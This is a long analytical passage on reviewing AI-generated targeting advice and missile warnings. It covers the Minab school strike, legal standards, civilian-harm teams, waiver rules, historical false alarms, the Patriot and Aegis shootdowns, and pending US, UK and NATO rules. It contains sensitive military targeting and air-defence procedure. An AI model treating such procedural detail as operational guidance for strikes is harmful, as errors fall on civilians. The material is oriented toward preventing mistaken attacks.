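The duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after the first missile. According to Just Security, three missiles struck the Minab compound, and after the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents. Later reporting put the number that hit the school at two. It is not publicly known whether anyone examined the result of the first strike before the next missile arrived. If planners programmed all the missiles in advance with no pause to check the results, they removed the opportunity to stop the attack after it began. A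 unit can guard against this by setting a last cancellation point for each weapon and naming the person who will check for new information.

### The reasonable commander and AI advice

Courts judge a commander's decision by the information available at the time. In 1944 Lothar Rendulic, a German general, had much of northern Norway destroyed because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had appeared real to him. Later courts have paid more attention to what a commander should have worked out. When the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, it asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

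An officer who approves a target because the screen displays 91 percent may sincerely believe that the strike is lawful. Under the American position, as Just Security describes it, a good-faith belief is enough only if it is also reasonable. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use decision-support software, but thinks that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. It recommends designing systems so that users have the means and enough time to check an output against another source.

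Lawyers disagree about whether AI makes the duty to take feasible precautions stricter or looser. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that AI can make it stricter. Bo writes that targeting platforms include functions to flag old data and prompt further checks. If a military has such a function, failing to set it up properly could itself breach the duty. By the same logic, a military has less excuse for not searching public maps once a search takes seconds. Reports conflict on what Maven could flag before the strike, so it is unclear whether this argument applies to Minab.

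Woodcock and Dorsey worry that the opposite will happen. If armed forces come to regard very fast targeting as normal, an hour-long check may start to seem unreasonable, and the standard for "feasible" will fall. They cite reports that US forces struck about 5,000 targets in 96 hours (about 52 an hour), including 2,000 generated by xAI's model Grok. They also argue that when information passes through many systems, investigators find it harder to establish who knew what, so more deaths may come to look like reasonable mistakes.

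Both can happen in the same headquarters, since one concerns what software makes possible and the other what a busy staff will come to accept. A sensible test is who set the deadline. If an enemy crew is about to launch a missile, there may be time for only one look. On the first day of a planned campaign, the attacker chooses the timetable and the number of targets, and choosing to bomb a thousand buildings in one morning should not reduce its duty to check each one. Bo's view is therefore more persuasive for fixed sites. No court appears to have decided the point in a case about AI advice.

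### The United Nations findings on Minab

The UN Human Rights Council's independent fact-finding mission on Iran published its report on 17 September 2026. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports the mission's finding that the school building was "the intended point of impact". This rules out a stray missile or incidental damage from the attack on the base next door. The mission also found the school "clearly identifiable" and concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) summarises the basis for this conclusion as a reckless failure to verify the target.

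The mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and videos for its report, which also covers Iran's crimes against its own population. It asked the US government for information and meetings in June and received no answer. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report isn't binding. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called for compensation for victims and independent investigations.

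The finding that the attack was indiscriminate is open to dispute. One kind of indiscriminate attack is one that is not directed at a specific military objective, as when gunners shell a whole town. At Minab, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. Arguably, an attacker who has not checked what a building is has not directed the attack at a military objective in any meaningful sense. But a poorly verified attack on a single building may instead breach the duty to take precautions without being indiscriminate. Specialists critical of the United States have faulted the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) expresses no doubt that both the United States and Israel committed war crimes during the conflict, but rejects the mission's analysis. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

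Whether the strike was a war crime depends largely on what those involved knew. Human Rights Watch considers a serious violation a war crime if the person acted deliberately or recklessly. Just Security, writing before the mission reported, argues that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. Bo takes a position between these, treating a gross failure to verify as possible evidence of intent or recklessness. An analyst's unread note from 2019 does not show that the commander knew about the school. A dismissed alert would be stronger evidence if investigators could connect it to the person who approved the strike. The mission did not have the Pentagon's records, so it could not determine what those involved knew.

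The mission also examined a strike the same day on a sports complex and residential area in the city of Lamerd, which killed 22 civilians. US Central Command denies responsibility. Rona reports that the mission found this attack disproportionate because the weapon chosen scatters fragments over a wide area. If that is right, the failure was in choosing the weapon and estimating the harm, and identifying the target better might not have prevented it.

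### Civilian-harm specialists and red teams

The United States had already studied how a team can misread a target. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, an American strike team followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. The team had intelligence that a similar car might be part of another attack. It concluded that the driver was carrying explosives and fired a missile, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

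Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported that November that he had found no violation of law. He attributed the deaths to mistakes in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. After linking the car to the warning, the team interpreted ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer who wasn't looking for a child could easily miss it. He recommended placing someone with the strike team whose job is to question its conclusions, sharing information better, and reviewing how teams check for civilians.

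People who question a team's conclusions in this way are called a red team. In the eight hours available at Kabul, a red team could have asked what an innocent driver's day would look like and whether anything in the video ruled that out. A red team should work from the original video and intelligence reports, because a summary written by the team it is questioning will probably repeat that team's assumptions. The earlier evidence on assigned devil's advocates is a reason to expect only modest benefits, and Said's findings include no test of whether red teams prevent mistaken strikes.

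Civilian-harm specialists give a targeting team information it may not have. They map schools, clinics, markets and water supplies before anyone proposes a target, and find out when people use them. They can add places to the no-strike list, suggest a safer time for an attack and help investigate reports of deaths afterwards. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to place such specialists in its commands and create a centre to support them. Human Rights Watch counts teams advising on the civilian environment among the improvements US forces made in recent years.

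The teams at Kabul and Minab needed different kinds of help. The Kabul team misinterpreted hours of video, so someone needed to challenge its reasoning. At Minab, the reasoning that led to the strike could have been sound even though the record it relied on was false. A red team that read only the target file might have agreed with it, but a specialist who had mapped the town's schools would have had a reason to object.

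The Pentagon has since made deep cuts to the civilian-harm teams. Reports in early 2025 described plans to close the policy office for this work and the centre, which Congress had written into law. Lawfare argues that the Minab investigation should consider Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's moves to dismantle these structures. The University of Western Australia's *Six months into the US‑Iran war* quotes his complaint about "stupid rules of engagement". An officer who hears that from the defence secretary may be more reluctant to ask for a delay. No published count shows how many targets the specialists used to remove or change, so the cuts' effect on civilian deaths is hard to estimate.

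### One building, four possible decisions

The file on the suspected weapons store from the earlier example contains an eleven-year-old label, one informant's account from eight months ago and a recent image of two unmarked lorries. Suppose the reviewer then finds a local directory from last year that lists a bakery at the address, and an intercepted call from yesterday that mentions rockets in a building on the same street. The software still displays 91 percent, but the reviewer estimates a 60 percent chance that the building holds weapons and rates analytic confidence as low.

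#### Collect more

Collecting more information is the best decision if a drone is available. The order should state what the commander needs to know, such as whether people queue for bread at dawn or armed men guard the door. It should also set a deadline and specify what decision would follow from each answer. "Watch the building" is too vague because another picture of two lorries would satisfy the order without changing the decision. The team should also try to find out which building the caller meant, since the rockets may be next door.

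#### Hold

If cloud or other missions prevent a new image until tomorrow, the commander can hold the target, keeping it off the strike list until a named officer reviews it at a fixed time. Without a named officer and a fixed time, a new shift can put the target back on the list without reviewing it, or staff can forget about it while the rockets leave.

#### Reject

Suppose the drone films people queuing at dawn and leaving with bread, and nothing suggests a military use. The commander rejects the target. Staff then correct the database entry and add the bakery to the no-strike list. They should also keep looking for the rockets, because the bakery does not explain the call.

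#### Approve

Suppose the drone instead films men carrying rocket tubes inside at night, and a newer directory shows that the bakery has moved. A second reviewer, who has not seen the software's score, reaches the same conclusion. The target can now pass vetting, but the remaining checks apply. Two families live next door, and the stored rockets could explode and damage their home. Analysts might recommend using a smaller weapon or striking when the families are away. If a strike would still cause excessive harm, the commander must not approve it. Otherwise, the approval should require a final check of the site before launch and name someone who can cancel the attack.

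#### The cost of waiting

Suppose hitting a bakery would cost 1,000 units of harm and failing to destroy a real store would cost 100. Striking now has an expected cost of 0.4 × 1,000, or 400. Rejecting the target now costs 0.6 × 100, or 60. Collecting evidence for a day uses drone time worth 5 units and carries a 10 percent chance that the rockets leave. Suppose also that the new images would mistake a bakery for a store 1 percent of the time and a store for a bakery 10 percent of the time. The expected cost of collecting is then

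5 + (0.6 × 0.1 × 100) + (0.4 × 0.01 × 1,000) + (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 100) ≈ 20

Collecting more information is by far the best choice here. Waiting carries a greater loss if the enemy could fire the rockets at a town. If the loss from leaving a real store intact rises to 1,000 units, collecting is still better than striking at once as long as the chance of missing the opportunity during the wait is below about 61 percent. At 90 percent, the loss from collecting is about 555 units, compared with 400 for an immediate strike.

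The law may still forbid that strike. It sets no percentage for doubt, but a 60 percent estimate and an unexplained bakery listing leave substantial doubt about whether an ordinarily civilian building is a military target. Urgency limits which checks are feasible, but it does not change what the building is. The commander could divert a drone from a less important task for 20 minutes, contact the informant again, warn the town or prepare to shoot the rockets down. The ICRC notes that armed forces already recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. A commander should therefore ask how much a shorter check could reveal before assuming that the only options are to strike now or lose a day.

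### Waivers

The following rules on who may waive an AI warning are a proposal. The person who grants the waiver should at least have authority to approve the strike. If the missing check concerns what the target is, the decision should go one level higher, because the commander who wants the strike may be too ready to accept the evidence for it. The analyst who proposed the target, the reviewer and the software company's staff should not be allowed to sign a waiver.

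A commander can waive a headquarters rule but not the law. Suppose the rule requires an image no more than 30 days old and the newest is 46 days old. A commander might reasonably proceed if two independent informants visited the site last week and both describe the same military use. But the commander may not approve a strike while there is unresolved doubt about whether the building is a bakery, or skip a feasible attempt to verify the target.

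The written waiver should include:

- the exact warning or missing check, and the time it appeared;
- why the unit can't complete the check before the strike, and what it would lose by waiting;
- the evidence that the commander is relying on instead, with the date of each observation;
- the legal adviser's advice and any reviewer's objection, in their own words;
- the commander's name, the time of the decision, and when the waiver expires;
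- what new information would cancel the strike, and who is watching for it.

An officer could write "operational necessity" for any target, so it is not a sufficient reason. In the example of the old image, the commander could instead write three things that an investigator can check: that cloud has blocked new pictures for six weeks, that the unit expects the launchers to leave tonight, and that the strike will stop if the drone's camera shows civilians on arrival.

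A signature may also affect whether a court can hold someone responsible. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge over Minab than a war crime. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to carry it out. A signed waiver would help show what the commander knew. Commanders would then have a reason to read the warning carefully, but also a reason to avoid creating a record. The software should therefore block the target until someone completes the check or signs, as with expired entries.

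Each waiver should cover one target. If 200 of the sites on a first-day list had expired images, a commander who spent five minutes on each would need almost 17 hours to sign all the waivers. Planners who knew this would have a strong reason to obtain new images in the weeks before the attack, or to leave those sites for a later day.

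## Reviewing a warning when only minutes remain

A planner with an expired image can order a new one before a campaign begins, but officers watching for a missile attack have much less time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, a submarine-launched missile can arrive sooner, and an air-defence crew may have one minute. These officers and crews can carry out a useful check only if someone has already decided who takes part, what evidence counts and what happens if no answer comes in time. Such rules have been part of missile warning and air defence doctrine for decades, but applying them to AI warnings is still partly a proposal.

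### From the duty officer to the president

Much of what the public knows about American missile warning procedures comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). The two senators wrote it after a series of false alarms, and procedures may have changed since.

In one missile-warning system, satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars track the missile itself minutes later. This is called dual phenomenology, meaning detection by two different physical effects. Other hot or bright things can look like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite, and a second infrared satellite might produce the same false detection, but a radar will not find a missile there.

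Officers at four command posts assess the data. One is at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that judges whether an attack is under way. In 1980 another was at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. The Pentagon had the other two. If the data are ambiguous, the posts hold a conference by telephone, and more senior people join as the threat looks more credible:

| Conference | Who takes part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
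|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | 0 |

Duty officers held about seven conferences a day, while senior officers joined one every four or five months. None of the four threat assessments involved an attack. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). Computer errors caused the other two.

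Reviewers can also check whether sensors reported in the expected order. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) describes an earlier conference that lasted seven minutes. The warning came from a radar that should have been among the last to see an attack, so an attack seemed very unlikely from the start.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The data came from an exercise. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that account. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion, because staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and nobody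 could fully explain how the data reached the live display.

The warning centre contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Relations with Moscow were also calm enough for officers to doubt the warning from the start. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, NORAD later built a separate site for testing software so that simulated attacks could not enter the live system again.

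The next alarms, which had a different cause, began at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Soon afterwards it showed 200. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first warning, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 as having already landed, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter.

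Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Officers could check the sensors because satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to every post, as well as through NORAD's computers. Data from the other radars came only through NORAD, so the posts were less able to check warnings based on them.

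Investigators traced the fault to a chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the error because their screen got its data by another route. The fault recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again.

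NORAD then removed the space for missile numbers from the test message and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officer to compare, under most conditions, the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers. These changes would work equally well for AI software, since none depends on knowing why the software made a mistake.

Starting the engines was a sensible response to an unconfirmed warning because SAC could reverse it, but it still carried risk. A Pentagon official could not assure reporters that Soviet officers wouldn't respond to an American alert with one of their own. On 3 June, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the threat assessment conference had started the aircraft's launch procedure and the all-clear did not stop it.

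Hart and Goldwater conclude that the United States was not close to nuclear war, because people evaluated the data correctly. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the same errors during a crisis, or at the same time as a Soviet missile test, could have led officers to do more than start engines. The senators worried instead about whether staff could have handled a real attack that began during the confusion of a false alarm. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

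### One officer's judgment in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Relations with the United States were very tense, as Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a false alarm before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket motors.

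Petrov later explained that he distrusted the new system and thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors could have disagreed with him, so it is uncertain what would have happened if he had reported an attack. But the Soviet system depended heavily on his judgment at that moment, whereas American officers in 1979 and 1980 could compare several displays and sources.

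His reasoning was good, but it would not make a safe general rule. By his test, the false alarm of November 1979 would have seemed real because it showed a large attack, and a real attack with five missiles would have seemed false. The absence of radar confirmation is better evidence of a false alarm, provided the missiles have been in flight long enough for radar to detect them.

### The Patriot shootdowns

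On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

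The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several smaller failures behind the first case. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could match them. The Tornado's identification device, which should answer a coded radio signal to show that the aircraft is friendly, was faulty, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of codes in use. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

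The crew had about a minute to decide. In training, they had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

The person who decided to fire followed the rules. US Central Command's investigation found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Blaming the crew would therefore not have fixed the cause. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the US Army researcher Hawley (2007) traces the errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures did not include this information. An Army inquiry criticised that training for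 relying on "rote drills".

Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, explains why even a rare error mattered. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to about one error per 20,000 sorties. But American Patriot units fired on only 11 objects, so 18 percent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. A test that reported only the error rate per sortie would have made the system look very safe.

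The panel judged that largely automatic operation would be necessary against a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. All nine ballistic missile engagements succeeded or probably succeeded, which is a reason to restrict automatic firing to the conditions that need it rather than abolish it.

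### How Aegis crews choose a mode in advance

Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, lets a crew make much of the decision before a threat appears. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how crews write "doctrine statements" that specify how the system should respond to an object based on features such as its speed, height, direction and identification signal. The captain and crew choose which statements to activate for the waters they are in and the threat they expect.

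The crew also chooses how much the system may do by itself. In manual and semi-automatic modes, people decide whether to fire. In Auto-Special mode, which is for attacks too fast for people to handle one missile at a time, the ship fires at anything that matches the active statements unless a person stops it. A separate switch blocks firing in hardware, so it does not depend on software that may have made a mistake.

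Scharre contrasts this with the F/A-18 shootdown. By his account, a Patriot commander ordered the launchers to "ready" without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched. An order to change readiness should never also authorise firing. Crews also need to see the current mode on the same screen as the warning.

Choosing modes carefully does not guarantee good decisions. The crew of USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, still shot down an airliner. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived.

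### Settling the rules before the alarm

These cases suggest that a unit should require more evidence for an action that would do more harm if it were mistaken. The following rules illustrate how this could work for a warning from AI software, though no armed force is known to use them in this form.

| Action | Evidence needed | If the signals still conflict at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Sound sirens, move people to shelter, start engines | One working sensor | Go ahead |
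| Fire an interceptor | Two kinds of sensor, and a check for friendly aircraft | Fire only if no aircraft could be on that path |
| Strike back at another country | A confirmed attack and an order from the lawful authority | Do not strike |

The criteria should describe the weapons this enemy has, and the unit should test the criteria against recordings of friendly and civilian flights before using them. If the unit moves to busier airspace, it needs to test them again. A missing identification signal should not count as confirmation that an object is hostile, because a broken device also sends no signal.

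Independent confirmation requires a separate path from the sensor to the officer's screen. If one program processes both the satellite and radar data, an error in that program can make them appear to agree. At least one display should bypass that program, as the direct sensor lines did in 1980.

An automatic mode should have limits on area, type of target, number of shots and time, and turn itself off when it reaches any of them. A battery that loses its link to headquarters should lose permission to fire automatically at anything that could be an aircraft. Cancelling an alarm should cancel every action the alarm started. Units can test this in exercises by giving the all-clear halfway through and counting the actions that continue.

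Everyone Hart and Goldwater consulted agreed that one command should decide whether an attack is under way and a separate one should respond to it. Hart and Goldwater admit that hardly anyone had studied the question formally, but the reasoning is persuasive because officers who are busy getting bombers off the ground have little attention left for evidence that the warning is false.

### When waiting is dangerous

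Waiting is dangerous when it removes an option that the unit can't recover. Bombers on a runway cannot take off after a missile has hit it, and an interceptor fired too late will miss. Hart and Goldwater warn that submarine missiles could destroy many radars and command posts early in an attack, so less information would be available later.

A crew should set its deadline for review by the last moment at which an action can still succeed, not by when the warning appears. Suppose an object is 60 seconds away and an interceptor must launch at least 20 seconds before impact. The crew has 40 seconds to call a neighbouring battery, try the other identification code and watch whether the object turns. Using all 40 leaves no time for a second shot if the first misses. A crew facing a confirmed ballistic missile should therefore fire early, while a crew whose only evidence is a doubtful software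 label should use most of the time to check it.

A country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate hours after a nuclear attack. It might lose some land-based missiles by waiting, but launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s when planners adopted the option of launching before enemy missiles landed. That option puts pressure on a president to decide before an actual explosion, which would be the best confirmation of an attack.

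### AI in missile warning

AI could reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and height. Other software could compare the heat of a launch with that of earlier launches or recognise a faulty sensor.

A filter that removes false alarms can also remove real missiles. Developers can use thousands of harmless events to measure how well it removes false alarms, but they have no recordings of a nuclear attack on the United States to measure how often it would remove real missiles. They have to rely on test launches and simulations, which may not match an attack that uses a new missile or an unusual path. It would be safer for the software to mark a doubtful object on the display than to delete it.

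Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Pentagon has also called for proposals, due by September, for software that would merge radar, satellite images, video and classified reports. It would display the results within five seconds, preferably two. Its alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst, to a person who supervises and can intervene, or into "automated workflows".

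Quickly merging sensor readings into a single score would be valuable if it left officers more time to think. But in June 1980, officers recognised a false warning because the separate sensor displays were blank while the processed display showed missiles. A single score could hide that difference, so the screen should also show each sensor's own reading.

It is hard to establish how far AI has entered nuclear systems, and the following accounts differ mainly in which uses they count. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he expected this to become likely over the next decade. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning and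 intelligence analysis, although work continues on using AI to protect nuclear communications from cyberattack. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, but it includes uses such as intelligence analysis that can shape a nuclear decision from outside.

### Promises of human control

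In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would stay subordinate to human authority, but the command would use it to "enable and accelerate" decisions.

In an earlier and broader pledge, France, Britain and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover warning systems and intelligence reports as well as the launch order. Shanahan notes that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

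New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other arms control agreements. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that such agreements must turn principle into operational safeguards. A rule requiring a human to give the launch order would be a start, but a country could obey it while the human relied entirely on software that nobody had checked.

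### Errors that arrive before the final decision

A president who receives a warning works from a summary supplied by advisers rather than from radar data. The summary rests on assessments by other people and, increasingly, by software. If one of those assessments is wrong, even a careful decision by the president can be wrong.

An AI error made long before a warning arrives can make officers too ready to believe it. Suppose a warning is 100 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. If the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 10,000, the warning raises it to only about 1 percent. But if a chatbot had misread an intercepted message, and an intelligence report based on its answer had convinced everyone that the chance was 1 in 20, the same warning would raise their estimate to 84 percent. In 1979, calm relations gave officers a reason to doubt the warning on their screens, and a false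 report like this would have removed that reason.

Such a report could come from outside the nuclear system, as the one about the Chinese ship did. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know AI has shaped their view of a crisis and may have no time to ask. He would require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes periodic independent reviews of nuclear systems to look for ways AI could contribute to accidental or unauthorised use. Reviewers could plant a false AI-written report in an exercise and see whether anyone traces it before the simulated president has to decide. They could also rerun the exercise without the report. If the president then decides differently, the reviewers will have found an error that the president did not catch.

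## Requiring the review, recording it and testing whether it works

No government appears to require every step of the review described so far. The law of war obliges commanders to verify their targets whatever software they use, but it leaves the method to them. Governments have also written rules specifically for military AI. In early December 2026 the main ones were:

| Rule | Status | What it requires for decision support software |
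|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Binding inside the Pentagon, but the defence secretary can change it | Nothing, unless the software is part of a weapon system |
| US defence act for 2026 | Law | A standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses |
| US defence bills for 2027 | Pending | Training, testing and incident reports, with differences between House and Senate |
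| UK Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936 | Binding inside the Ministry of Defence, but not an act of Parliament | Risk assessment, testing, documentation and a responsible senior officer |
| NATO principles of responsible use | Political commitment by members | Lawful, traceable and reliable AI, with people accountable for it |
| REAIM declarations | Voluntary | Human responsibility and suitable safeguards |

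### American rules and bills

Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It covers some targeting functions, such as pointing out possible targets to an operator, when they are part of a weapon system, but not when they are in a separate program for drawing up target lists. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to close this gap. ARI (2026), a letter to Congress from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control. If so, the main restriction is the directive, which a defence secretary could weaken without asking Congress.

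The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 tells the department to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. It also says that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned models. A review rule that existed only in Pentagon policy might therefore be waived or dropped if someone complained that it caused delay.

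Congress has so far legislated more about AI models than about the decisions people make with them. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that the act requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's models and a committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI. Assessments under such a framework could show how often a model misreads cargo manifests, but the framework would not require an analyst to check the model's reading of a particular manifest.

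The bills for 2027 come closer to requiring such a review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House text would require guidelines for AI that influences decisions on the use of force, including software for developing targets and recommending attacks. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes this as an update to Directive 3000.09 that would have to cover audits, testing, training and human intervention. The Senate text would sort military AI into two tiers by risk and have staff trained to question and override its outputs. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the Senate committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

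Negotiators can drop any of these safeguards. The House passed its bill in July, and ASA expected no vote on a compromise until after the midterm elections (*FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee draft (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

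Separate U.S. Senate bills are more specific. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, names target recommendation among the uses it covers. An official at the level of under secretary or above would have to approve each such use in writing, after testing, a legal review and arrangements for keeping logs. Staff would also need procedures for sending uncertain outputs to further human review. This requirement is close to a review threshold, but the bill does not specify what level of confidence or consequence would trigger review, and it applies the duty only "as appropriate to the application".

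U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would cover AI that recommends targets only when it is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this excludes Maven, which helps plan strikes but is not itself a weapon. Three House members introduced a bill in July to ensure that people make the final decision on lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The Minab strike may well have met that standard, since Central Command maintains that people make all such decisions.

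### Britain, NATO and international promises

Britain's JSP 936, published in November 2024, applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence, including software that only advises. In publications of this kind, "must" marks an order to staff and "should" marks advice. However, Parliament did not pass JSP 936, and the ministry can rewrite it.

NATO members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and in 2023 a NATO board began work on a certification standard to put them into practice. NATO has since bought its own version of Maven. The principles call for traceable AI but do not specify what a targeting cell must record, so each country decides that for its own forces.

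The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) international summits began in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the closing declaration, but the United States and China did not. States also held informal exchanges at the United Nations in June, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) provided a briefing for them. These talks may lead to a treaty, but for now a government can ignore them without breaking any law.

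### Whether the requirements would cost too much speed

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that cannot write laws, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from campaign groups, research institutes and a university, none of them a serving Pentagon official who could have made the military's case against more requirements.

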